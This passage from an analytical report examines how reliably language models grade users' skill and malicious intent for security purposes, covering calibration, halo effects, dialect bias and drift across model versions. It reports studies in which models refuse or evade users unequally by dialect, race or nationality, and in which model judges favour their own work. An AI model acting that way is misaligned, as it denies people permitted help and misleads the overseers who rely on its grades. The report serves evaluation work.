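Fifteen raters whose errors were all independent would do much better from the same starting point, because the full 60 points of error would shrink to 4:

share that reflects real differences = 40 / (40 + 4) ≈ 91%

Agreement between copies would overstate their accuracy. Two separate panels of 15 copies would have a reliability of 70/72, or about 97%, because shared mistakes count as agreement. More copies would raise that figure, but the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences could not exceed 40/70, or about 57%. Cao and Huang's voting method raised kappa for the same reason.

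Human analysts aren't fully independent either. They attend the same courses and read the same reports, and several US agencies jointly produced the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. Still, two investigators working separately are likely to bring different experience to a case and notice different things, while two runs of one model differ mainly by chance.

Using models from different developers should help if they make different mistakes, but they may have learned from much of the same text. A company can test this by having experts independently grade a set of accounts, then checking whether the models tend to be wrong about the same ones. If they do, adding another model will make the panel's grades more consistent but not much more accurate.

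## How closely do model grades match experts' grades?

Nobody has published a study comparing a language model's grades of users' skill or intent with security analysts' independent grades of the same users. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks, such as deciding whether a security alert is a real attack, rating how dangerous a web request is, or applying a platform's content rules. Models often rank cases in roughly the same order as experts, but their scores can be consistently far too high or too low. A few dozen expert-graded cases are enough to correct most of that error, but not disagreements about individual cases. Those disagreements were large in the most thorough study, which looked at student essays.

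### Security alerts

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, gave six network security analysts at a university an AI agent that investigated alerts and drafted reports, mostly using a fairly small model. The agent's verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) matched the analyst's final verdict on 72 of 108 alerts, or 67%. The paper's breakdown of the verdicts implies a kappa of about 0.50.

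Most of the mismatches came from the agent's caution. Analysts closed as benign 26 of the 40 alerts it had marked "uncertain", and 15 of those 26 concerned the same kind of network tunnel. The analysts knew that students at the university often set up such tunnels, but the agent had no tool that could provide this information. The agent judged seven alerts malicious that analysts judged benign. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear mistake by the agent and the other six judgment calls.

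The 67% would probably have been lower if the analysts had decided without first reading the agent's draft. They also chose which alerts to give the agent.

*An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' grades with experts' grades on 240 web requests, 200 of them attacks. The models identified the type of attack, or recognised that there was none, 93 to 95% of the time. But they matched the experts' rating of the danger, on a five-level scale, only 35 to 55% of the time. They rated 41 to 60% of the requests too high and 3 to 18% too low.

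Disagreement among the experts probably explains little of this. Before any discussion, pairs of experts had a weighted kappa of 0.71 to 0.80, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses. On 180 more requests, mostly from real systems, the models did somewhat better, matching the experts' grades exactly 46 to 68% of the time.

The models also explained what each request was meant to do, which Sun and colleagues call "intent". This is the intent of the code, not of the person who sends it, so good results on this task are very weak evidence that a model can grade a user's intent.

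Other researchers have used recorded attacks, so they knew the right answer without asking an analyst. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), models received 135 alerts and the relevant network records. GPT-5 was nearly perfect at recognising false alarms and did well on real attacks.

Models did far worse when they had to find the evidence themselves. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,247 security alerts, 225 of them from an attack, and a tool for searching the surrounding logs. They tried five common ways of organising the model's work, and each missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. When the searches returned nothing, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking the model to review its own decisions corrected 16 wrong ones but made 79 right ones wrong.

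The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it, and a third requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. With the same underlying model, this system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, although it sent more alerts to analysts (18.4%, compared with 8.5 to 14.0%). An accuracy figure therefore applies to the combination of model, instructions, tools and evidence that was tested. A company that tests Claude's grades on complete account logs will learn little about how accurate they are when Claude has to search for the relevant conversations.

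### Threat reports and content rules

Anthropic's study of banned accounts also relied on matching attackers' behaviour to ATT&CK techniques, a task for which some expert comparisons exist. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (Das, Banik and colleagues, 2026), two security researchers independently checked 147 such matches in 25 threat reports and agreed with each other with a weighted kappa of 0.67. They then settled their differences, and four models' judgments agreed with the settled answers with a kappa of 0.66 to 0.80.

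The 0.67 compares two individual experts, each of whom made mistakes, while the 0.80 compares the best model with answers from which discussion had removed many mistakes. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the model outperformed the experts. A fair test would compare each expert's first answers with a standard set by other experts.

For the same reason, agreement between two people is not a strict ceiling on a model's score, although *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) treats it as one. In that study, pairs of annotators judged whether videos were harmful, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.42 in France, 0.48 in Sweden and 0.65 in Italy. The model's agreement with the final labels was also lowest in France and highest in Italy. The study reasonably attributes the French result more to the annotators' disagreement than to the model's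 French. Without the figures for human agreement, the model would have looked worse at French. Such figures are often missing. *CTI-HAL* (2025), which presents a dataset of threat reports, found that none of the earlier human-labelled datasets it reviewed had measured agreement between annotators.

Several models can also make the same mistake. In *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), three models identified ATT&CK techniques in 45 reports on malware behaviour. They found most of the techniques, with an F1 of 0.71. But all three missed "masquerading" (disguising something malicious as legitimate), which was labelled in 21 of the reports, so a majority vote among them would have missed it too.

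The most favourable figures come from content moderation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that estimates how much of a platform's content breaks its rules. Its developers check the model's labels against the majority vote of three people before publishing estimates. In internal tests, the model's accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers' accuracy. This is good enough for estimating a total, because wrongly flagged posts offset wrongly cleared ones. Mistakes about individual users don't cancel out, because banning an innocent person doesn't make up for missing an attacker.

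### Similar rankings, different scores

A model can agree with experts about which cases are worse and still give very different ratings. Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, asked 50 IT and security professionals and five models to rate 18 descriptions of a company's security practices from 0 (low risk) to 10. The models' average ratings correlated at 0.81 with the professionals' averages, but the models rated the risk lower overall, with an average of 1.94 compared with the professionals' 3.60.

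The models in this study rated risk lower than the professionals did, while those in Sun and colleagues' study rated danger too high. A company therefore can't assume that a model that was too harsh or too lenient on another task will err the same way with its users. The professionals also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44 points, which means many of them must have given ratings as low as the models'.

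Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, studied this problem in much more detail, using models from four developers to grade 2,377 student essays at least three times each. Twelve models graded 977 practice essays in Portuguese for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is marked out of 1,000. Eleven of them also graded 1,400 essays in English.

On the Portuguese essays, every model's scores had a correlation with the human scores of between 0.47 and 0.56. Anyone choosing a model by correlation would have seen little difference between them. Yet Llama 3.3 scored the essays 30 points higher than people did on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, a gap of 219 points. (For essays, greater severity means lower marks.)

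On the English essays, the average scores of the two trained human raters differed by no more than 1% of the scale. The average scores of the most and least severe of the eleven models differed by 15 to 33% of the scale, depending on the set of essays. Eleven raters will naturally spread further apart than two, but after Sunkavalli adjusted for this, the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

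Correlation can't detect such an offset because it uses only each score's distance from that rater's average. If a model adds 20 points to every score, its average also rises by 20, so the distances stay the same. In this invented example, two models grade the risk of five accounts, and the company restricts any account that scores 60 or more.

| Account | Analysts' score | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
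| 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 35 | 25 | 55 |
| 3 | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 65 | 55 | 85 |
| 5 | 80 | 70 | 100 |
| Restricted | 4 and 5 | 5 only | 3, 4 and 5 |

Both models' grades have a correlation of 1 with the analysts' grades. But Model A does not restrict account 4 and Model B restricts account 3, both against the analysts' judgment. An offset between a model's grades and the analysts' causes the most wrong decisions where many cases lie just beyond the cut-off.

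Amazon's Nova Lite scored the Brazilian essays 148 points too low on average. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays were ones that people had passed but the model failed.

### Why repeated grading doesn't remove the error

The models were fairly consistent when they graded the same essay more than once. Nine of the twelve reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single grading, and the other three needed an average of two. One model gave each essay the same score every time when run at a setting that removes most of the deliberate randomness from a model's output.

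Such a model is perfectly repeatable, but it can still score every essay 148 points too low.

Sunkavalli measured how much of the variation in scores came from each source:

- 60% came from differences between the essays and their topics.
- 17% came from some models being more severe than others.
- 15% came from models disagreeing about particular essays or topics.
- 8% came from a model scoring the same essay differently on different occasions.

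Averaging repeated gradings reduces only the last 8%, not the other two kinds of disagreement, which together are four times as large.

### What 10, 30 and 100 graded cases achieved

An anchor set can remove the offset. The company works out the average difference between the experts' scores and the model's, then adds it to all the model's later scores. With Nova Lite, the company would add about 148 points, so a score of 470 would become 618 and the essay would pass.

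Sunkavalli tested this on essays outside the anchor set. Averaged across the models, the typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. The first 10 essays gave about three-quarters of the improvement seen with 100.

Simple arithmetic explains why the gains run out so quickly. Let d be the typical disagreement about a single essay after a perfect correction of the offset. An offset estimated from n essays will itself be wrong by about d/√n. The two errors combine as follows:

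typical error = √(d² + d²/n) = d × √(1 + 1/n)

If d is 159 points, the formula reproduces the measured results.

| Anchor essays | Error from the formula | Measured error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 191 |
| 10 | 167 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 | 160 |

Even with a million anchor essays, the error would be 159 points, because the correction moves every essay's score by the same amount, whether or not the model misjudged that essay.

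Calibration with 100 essays cut the share of essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. But it raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so 26% of all the essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark.

A model whose scores correlate weakly with the experts' will make many such errors even with no offset at all. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off is in the middle, the share of cases on opposite sides of it depends only on the correlation r:

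share misclassified = arccos(r) / 180°

Nova Lite's correlation of 0.47 gives a share of 34%. The actual share was lower, probably in part because the pass mark was below the middle of the human scores. A model would need a correlation of about 0.95 to get the share down to 10%.

Some of the 26% may be the human graders' mistakes. Their scores came from websites that correct practice essays and publish one set of scores per essay, so nobody knows how well a second grader would have agreed. Two trained raters did score one set of the English essays. One rater wrongly failed only 4% by the other's standard, while the uncalibrated models wrongly failed between 11% and 86%.

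A single correction also works badly if a model's offset varies along the scale. On two of the four English sets, the models gave relatively high grades to weak essays and relatively low grades to strong ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Sunkavalli tried stretching the scores as well as shifting them, which reduced the error on the Portuguese essays to 154 points, but the gain was too small to be sure it was real. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse than the simple shift, with an error of 178, because it fitted random variation in the anchor set.

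The correction may not carry over to new instructions either. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones considerably changed how harshly some models graded, and rewording the English instructions changed which models were harshest. An anchor set for user grades would need real accounts, graded with the exact instructions the company uses.

Grading errors on essays are a poor guide to how large the errors would be for accounts, because the essay writers had no reason to hide their ability and all the evidence was on the page. The arithmetic still applies to any task, though, and the offset needs to be measured for each one.

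Models and people may find different cases hard to judge. This matters if a company, unable to fix individual disagreements through calibration, sends only the hard cases to analysts. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models with eight people who had rated 1,600 news summaries. To estimate how hard each summary was to judge, it adjusted for each rater's severity and the summary's quality, then measured how much the ratings still varied. The larger models' estimates had a rank correlation with the expert raters' of 0.69 for quality, but only 0.09 for difficulty. Disagreement among several models is therefore an unreliable way to find the accounts that most need an expert, so analysts should also check some on which the models agree.

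### Stated probabilities need a separate test

Calibration with an anchor set doesn't show whether a model's stated probabilities are right. To test those probabilities, a company has to find out which accounts were actually malicious, since even a model that ranks the accounts perfectly can be overconfident.

There is little evidence on how closely models match experts in security work, and it is dated. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested three models on 350 threat reports and found them inconsistent and overconfident. Examples or extra training only partly improved the results. Current models may well do better, but nobody has published how often users are malicious when a model puts the chance at 80%. Until a company has measured this for its own users, it should treat the number as a score rather than a probability.

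The test also has to reflect the base rate of malicious accounts. If half the accounts in a test are malicious, a model can learn to give probabilities that are right for the test but much too high for ordinary use, where very few users are attackers.

### How to validate grades of users

A useful study would start with accounts that nobody has flagged, because a model's accuracy can depend heavily on how the sample was chosen. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers judged that 83.7% of posts moderated by the social network Bluesky were unsafe, compared with only 2.7% of randomly chosen posts. A model that called every post unsafe would be right 83.7% of the time on the first group and 2.7% of the time on the second. ARiES covers only banned accounts, so even perfect agreement with analysts on those 832 accounts would not show how Claude grades innocent users.

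A small random sample is still not enough to count missed attackers. Suppose a company has a million accounts and has flagged 10,000 of them. Analysts read 300 of the unflagged ones and find nobody malicious. The true rate among unflagged accounts could be as high as about 1% (3 divided by 300, a standard rule for 95% confidence). That would be 9,900 attackers, nearly as many as all the flagged accounts. The company should also sample heavily from unflagged accounts that discuss hacking, then weight the results to reflect how common such accounts are. It should include verified security professionals too, because they are the innocent users a model is most likely to misjudge.

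At least two analysts should grade each account from the original logs, without seeing the model's grade, its summary or whether the company banned the user. In Banstola and colleagues' study, the analysts had read the AI's draft, and Anthropic's reviewers had read the model's report before they judged its harm tiers. The study should report how closely the analysts agreed before they discussed their grades. In Sun and colleagues' study, experts reached a kappa of 0.93 to 0.97 on one task after feedback and discussion, and the researchers rightly don't count this as evidence of reliability.

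The analysts could grade each account twice, first from the same log the model saw and then with whatever else they can find, such as who owns the target network. If the model disagrees with their first grade, it has probably misread the log. If the analysts change their own grade after seeing the extra information, the log didn't contain enough evidence, so a better model wouldn't help.

Agreement with analysts can't fully show that a model's grades are correct, because both may make the same mistake. The company should therefore include some accounts whose users' skill and intent it already knows. It could test people's skill and then hire them to use the product, some with a harmful goal in a safe environment and others with an innocent goal that calls for similar requests. These people would be acting, but comparing the analysts' grades with their known skill and goals would show whether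 the analysts are a reliable standard.

Finally, the company should calibrate the model on one part of the sample and test it on the rest. For skill and intent separately, it should publish the average offset, the kappa and the number of users the model puts on the wrong side of each cut-off the company uses. The model calls would be cheap, since all 110,571 of Sunkavalli's cost about $460. Most of the expense would be analysts' time. If two analysts each spent an hour on each of 600 accounts, the study would take 1,200 hours, or roughly eight months of one person's work.

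## Do irrelevant impressions affect the grade?

Irrelevant cues affect models' judgments of people, and dialect has the largest known effect. There is weaker evidence that a model's view of one trait affects its grade for another. Nobody has published a test of either effect on grades of users' skill and intent. If those grades depend on a user's dialect, their country or how alarming the rest of the log looks, a single correction can't fix them the way it can fix a model that is too harsh on everyone.

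### Thorndike's officers

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, after studying the ratings that US Army officers gave their men. The officers had to judge physique, intelligence, leadership and character separately, but their ratings for physique correlated at 0.31 with those for intelligence and 0.39 with those for leadership. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* reports a correlation of about 0.67 between ratings of airmen's ability as officers and their ability as flyers. Thorndike thought such correlations were too high, and too similar to one another, to reflect the men's actual qualities.

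Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, describe three ways a halo effect can arise. A rater may form a general impression and grade every trait to match it, give too much weight to one striking feature, or fail to understand how the traits differ.

All three could affect the grading of accounts, either because apparent intent sways the skill grade or because apparent skill sways the intent grade. Suppose a user announces a plan to lock a hospital's files for ransom, then pastes commands from a beginners' tutorial. A rater who associates ransomware with professional gangs might grade the user "intermediate" when the commands show a novice. Polished code or fluent security jargon could also make a penetration tester's intent look malicious.

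Some traits are actually correlated, which psychologists call true halo. For example, hiding one's tracks on a network takes some skill and suggests a reason to hide, so it is fair evidence for both the skill grade and the intent grade. A correlation between the two grades therefore doesn't prove that either is wrong, as with the two grades in the Admiralty code.

It is no proof of a real connection either. The skill grade in ARiES has a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. Suppose the two were in fact unrelated, but Claude raised its skill grade by k standard deviations for every standard deviation by which the rest of the account looked worse. The correlation would be:

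k / √(1 + k²)

With k = 0.29, this comes to 0.28. A fairly mild halo effect could thus produce the whole correlation.

### Do models show more halo than people?

The simplest measure of halo is the average correlation between a rater's grades for different traits, but it counts true halo as error. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt thought this problem was so serious that they proposed a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research (*Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, 1993).

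Later methods first try to remove the correlation that comes from real differences in quality. In the essay study that measured models' severity, Sunkavalli predicted each score from the essay's quality, the rater's severity and the criterion's difficulty, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The correlation between the remainders for different criteria is the measure of halo. The remainders will correlate if a model regularly does things like giving an essay 20 points more than predicted for both grammar and argument.

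Halo averaged 0.26 across the twelve models on the Portuguese essays. Sunkavalli first compared this with trained people who had graded English essays on other criteria, and the models seemed to show about as much halo as the worst human raters, or more. When he had models grade the same English essays on the same criteria as the people, the models showed less halo than the people did.

| Comparison | Models' leftover correlation | Human raters' leftover correlation |
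| --- | --- | --- |
| Different essays and criteria | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one English set, 0.26 on another |
| Same essays and criteria, first English set | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays and criteria, second English set | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' figures rose steeply from the first comparison to the second, although their grades hadn't changed. The only difference was that Sunkavalli estimated the predictions in the second from people and models together instead of from people alone. A measure this sensitive to the method can't show whether models are better or worse than people, and he considers the question unresolved. He also notes that he ran the second comparison only after seeing the result of the first.

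Eckes and Jin looked instead for raters who graded hard and easy criteria as if they were equally difficult. In one of two sets of grades from a German language exam, they identified 3 of 12 raters as possibly showing a halo effect. But a statistical model that allowed for the effect fitted the grades no better than one that didn't.

Asking for one grade at a time seems to help, which is the more useful result for a company. Six of the cheaper models in Sunkavalli's study graded 125 essays again, with a separate call for each criterion. Their median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six models. This test was exploratory and doesn't show that the separate grades were more accurate. Still, a second call costs little, so it seems reasonable to grade skill and intent separately.

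Grading skill and intent in separate calls would help less if both calls read the same model-written summary, such as those Anthropic uses to review computer use. If the summary calls someone "a sophisticated attacker", a rater that sees only the summary will find both skill and malice, even if the original log supports only one of them. Both calls should grade the original log when it is short enough.

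There is also experimental evidence that an irrelevant fact can change a language model's judgment. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), researchers had a language model assess a business model and added a sentence about who backed it. Naming a famous backer, such as Elon Musk, instead of an unknown person shifted the assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points. A user who mentions a famous employer might get a similar benefit, though the researchers didn't test grades of people.

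### Varying skill and intent separately

An experiment could measure halo between skill and intent without a statistical model of true halo. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) studied how chatbots respond to different users by varying users' backgrounds and how the prompts signalled them, while keeping the task the same. A company could use the same design for skill and intent by writing four versions of each log, combining two levels of skill with two levels of intent.

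The evidence of skill might be a correction that only an expert would make, which the novice version leaves out. The evidence of intent might be a client's confirmation that it ordered the test, or a message about selling the stolen data. The target, the agent's work and the length of the log should be the same in every version. Here are invented results for 100 such logs.

| Evidence in the log | Average skill grade (1 to 5) | Share graded malicious |
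| --- | --- | --- |
| Novice, client confirms the test | 2.0 | 5% |
| Novice, plans to sell the data | 2.6 | 85% |
| Expert, client confirms the test | 4.0 | 15% |
| Expert, plans to sell the data | 4.6 | 95% |

The model's grades depend mostly on the right evidence. But a malicious plan adds 0.6 to the skill grade at both skill levels, and evidence of expertise adds 10 percentage points to the share graded malicious. The experimenters chose which evidence to combine, so neither effect can be true halo. The most important error is in the third row, where evidence of expertise triples the share of authorised testers graded malicious.

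Evidence that bears on only one trait is hard to write. Deleting a server's logs, for example, would be a poor choice for the expert version because it is also reasonable evidence of intent. Independent analysts should check the versions before a model grades them. The company could then repeat the test with separate calls, and with summaries instead of full logs, to see which of its procedures produces the smallest halo effect.

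### The same words in another dialect

A general impression can also come from how someone writes. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared how language models judged speakers of African American English and Standard American English. The models made mostly positive statements about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but judged speakers negatively when only their dialect suggested it. They were also more likely to recommend convicting speakers of African American English in hypothetical criminal cases.

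Much of this still held in early 2026. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on pairs of short texts with the same content. One text in each pair was in Standard American English and the other was in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, including forms such as "ain't" and the habitual "be". The models answered yes-or-no questions about the text or its writer.

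| Question | Change in "yes" answers for the African American version, in percentage points | Models that moved in this direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is this an educated speaker? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the message credible? | −14 | 14 of 19 |
| Did the person attend university? | −6 | 14 of 19 |
| Is the writer angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
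| Is the text toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The effect depended heavily on the question. The models' answers changed ten times as much when they were asked whether the person was an "educated speaker", which invites a judgment of style, as when they were asked whether the person had been to university. A skill grade based on how technical a user sounds would be closer to the first question. Asking instead what the user knew or corrected should reduce the effect, though Törnberg didn't test this.

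None of the questions was about malicious intent. The closest were about anger and toxicity, which he asked only for messages that already expressed frustration or confrontation. In one worrying result from the questions about crime, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never judged that the writer of a standard version had been in prison, but did so for 22% of the African American versions. Maverick was an extreme case among the 19.

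The experiment may overstate the gap in ordinary grading. Törnberg produced the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features to 35 standard texts, so those versions may be more uniform than real writing. The models also received ten texts at a time, usually a mix of the two dialects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports, based on 2,019 pairs of tweets with matching intent, that presenting the dialects together makes the bias worse. A company that grades one account per call would avoid that added bias.

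Dialects other than African American English are also affected. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the comparison and found covert bias in judgments about housing. They attribute the bias to both the race and the prestige that people associate with a dialect.

First names had much smaller effects. Törnberg inserted names that suggest different ethnic groups into otherwise identical descriptions. Of the 19 models, 18 were more likely to call people with Black names aggressive, but the average difference was only 1.2 percentage points. Arab names made models slightly more likely to judge someone intelligent and slightly less likely to judge them angry. Every model rated people with Arab and Black names as more hireable than people with white names, the opposite of the usual bias among employers.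 Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected on hiring, where outsiders often look for bias. If so, a fair result on one question is weak evidence that a model will be fair on others.

### Refusing a user is not the same as suspecting one

Most research on how models treat different users measures refusals or answer quality. These measures show how helpful a model is, but they are not grades of the user's intent.

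The earlier studies tested models that are now old. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) found that GPT-3.5 refused the same sensitive request more often when the user was younger, female or Asian American. Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024) put short user biographies before factual questions and found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 gave less accurate answers and withheld information more often when users said they had little education or poor English.

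A user's nationality affects how often models refuse requests. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests for help in gaining power or taking it from others, and on requests that didn't involve power but that a cautious model might refuse, such as explaining a type of scam. The system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) gave the user's country. Models refused users from China and its allies more often for every kind of request.

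The overall refusal rates understate this effect. Swapping the countries of the user and the person affected changed the rates by at most 1.7 percentage points. But models were also more likely to refuse when the person affected came from China or an allied country, so the two effects partly cancelled out.

Users who said they were AI agents faced about twice the odds of refusal on requests to shift power, and 1.4 times the odds on other requests. The language of the request also affected refusals, but differently in each model. Averaged across models, refusal rates in eight languages differed by no more than 5 percentage points. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, translation also changed models' grades of intent, though less than switching models did. A company therefore has to test the model it uses, since an average across models can hide a large bias in one of them.

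The 2026 studies of nationality and dialect didn't repeat Poole-Dayan and colleagues' test of education and fluency, so it is unclear whether current models still give worse answers to less educated or less fluent users. Researchers could easily add the biographies from that test to account logs and see whether the grades change.

Haq and Saldías show why a refusal is weak evidence of suspicion. They had Google's Gemma 3 complete sentences taken from Wikipedia, and it was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was a Black man than one who said he was a white man. Yet it almost never refused when the instruction was in African American English with no stated race. The models in Törnberg's study rated the same dialect as less educated and more toxic, though refusals alone would make it seem an advantage.

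Most of these refusals probably had nothing to do with danger. Haq and Saldías counted 1,743 responses as refusals, but only 38 were outright refusals on policy grounds. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt. The white user got the most outright refusals (15), while the Black user got by far the most evasions (630). This is unequal service, but Gemma 3 may not have judged the Black user's intentions to be any worse. Qwen 3, the second model in the study, did not refuse any of the users.

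Refusals can also rise even when the person asking stays the same. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports many more false refusals on tasks such as judging whether a text is polite when the prompt included a persona defined by social group. The choice of task and model also strongly affected false refusals.

### Finding a difference between groups

A reviewer who checks flagged accounts one at a time can't tell whether a model flags one group too often. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) found this problem when models checked other models' answers for bias. In the paper's main test, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 matching prompts about Americans. Four models checked the responses for bias. Two flagged nearly everything, whether or not it was a refusal, and the other two rarely flagged a refusal. Even a perfect checker would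 have missed the difference in refusal rates, because it saw only one response at a time.

Overall accuracy can hide the difference as well. Suppose a model wrongly marks 1% of innocent native English speakers as malicious and 2% of innocent people who learned English later. Its accuracy is nearly equal for the two groups, at 99% and 98%, but it falsely accuses the second group twice as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a company would need about 2,300 innocent accounts from each group. A validation study of 600 accounts would probably miss it.

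Rewriting the same accounts is more efficient. The company could take innocent logs, change only the user's dialect or stated country, and grade both versions. If b accounts get a worse grade after the change and c get a better one, Martorell and colleagues' measure of bias gives:

(b − c) / (b + c)

The result is 0 if changes go both ways equally often and 1 if every change is for the worse. If 30 accounts became "malicious" and 10 stopped being "malicious", the result would be (30 − 10)/40 = 0.5. If the rewriting didn't push grades in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The company should also look at the share of accounts that changed, because 40 changes among 500 accounts are a much bigger problem than 40 among 50,000.

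The rewriting has to preserve the meaning, which is hard with technical instructions, so native speakers of the dialect should check it. Stated nationality is easier to change, but it may be legitimate evidence in some investigations, such as when it contradicts other facts about the account. An innocent log without such a contradiction is a better test.

### When a model grades its own work

Anthropic uses Claude to grade people who use Claude, so nearly every log contains work by the grading model or a closely related one. Models that compare answers tend to favour their own, which researchers call self-preference. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier experiments that found this bias in several popular models, on tasks including translation and mathematical reasoning. A model's ability to recognise its own writing seems to contribute to the bias.

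A strong model may favour its own answers because they are better, so not all of this preference is error. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses studies that separate justified preference from error, for example by using tasks with checkable answers. It also reports evidence that models favour answers from their own family and from other models that behave similarly, so using a different version of Claude as the rater may not solve the problem.

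*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a model whether an answer is its own or another model's biases its judgment in both directions. Replacing the assistant's name with a neutral word is an easy way to guard against this in an account log, but the model may still recognise its own style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to reduce self-preference by changing both the style of responses and the data used in later training.

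All these experiments test how models grade the quality of text rather than a person's skill or intent. The hiring study comes closest, because it tests for self-preference when models assess job applicants, who may use a model to write their applications. Similarly, Claude might overrate the expertise of a user who has Claude draft technical instructions and then pastes them into a coding tool.

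The effect of self-preference on grades of agent logs is harder to predict. If Claude overrates its own code and also credits the user with work the agent did, the skill grade will be too high. For intent, Claude might treat its own cooperation as evidence that the request was acceptable, or it might judge the user more harshly because the code looks dangerous. These are guesses, since no published experiment has tested self-preference in grades of users' skill or intent.

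Testing it would require two agents and two raters. A Claude agent and a GPT agent would receive the same user messages, and a Claude rater and a GPT rater would each grade the user in both logs. In this invented example, the raters grade skill from 1 to 5.

| Rater | Log with Claude's work | Log with GPT's work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| GPT | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The user is the same in both logs, so a good rater should give the same grade. Claude gives 0.4 more when the work is Claude's, while GPT gives no more. The difference between those two gaps is:

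(3.8 − 3.4) − (3.5 − 3.5) = 0.4

Subtracting GPT's gap removes any advantage that both raters see in Claude's work, such as cleaner code, and any constant difference in severity between the raters. It can't show which rater is biased, because the same 0.4 would appear if GPT favoured its own work and Claude did not.

Self-preference would probably raise grades more in logs where the agent did most of the work. A novice who typed "continue" forty times would then gain more from it than an expert who wrote half the code. Calibration against analysts' grades would remove an increase that was the same for every user, but here a single correction would leave the novice's grade too high and the expert's too low.

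## Do grades change when the grading model changes?

Yes, grades often change a lot. Researchers have given the same essays, scientific papers and research proposals to successive versions of a model, and the average grade usually moved. Nobody has published such a test for grades of users' skill or intent, so the size of the effect there is unknown. But AI companies release new models every few months, and a company that upgrades its grading model could start grading its users as more dangerous even if their behavior hasn't changed.

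### Three reasons an average can move

Suppose a company's model marks 10% of the accounts it grades in May as malicious, and 15% in June. More attackers may have signed up, the company may have switched to a new model, or the procedure around the model may have changed. For example, new instructions can make the same model grade more harshly, and a new detector can send it a more suspicious selection of accounts.

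If the company has both models grade both months' accounts with the same instructions, it can separate the effect of the grader from other causes of change. The figures in this invented example are the shares of accounts graded malicious.

| | May's accounts | June's accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 10% | 11% |
| New model | 14% | 15% |

Switching to the new model adds 4 points in either month, while moving from May's accounts to June's adds 1 point with either model. The new model accounts for 4 of the 5 points. The remaining point could come from a change in the users or in the detectors that selected the accounts. To find out which, the company would need to grade a random sample of all its accounts from each month.

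### People drift and models jump

Researchers who study exams have known about changing raters for decades. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, distinguished between a rater who gradually departs from the agreed criteria during one session and raters who apply the criteria differently from one session to the next. According to Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, raters who drift tend to do so gradually, so their severity in one period depends on their severity in the period before:

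severity now = severity in the previous period + a random change

The typical size of the random change differs from rater to rater and is close to zero for the steady ones.

Hoskens and Wilson (2001) followed a group of essay raters through five periods and found that they drifted towards the average. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers a national exam from 2002 to 2014 and reports that individual raters' severity and consistency were unstable enough to make predictions from one exam to the next difficult.

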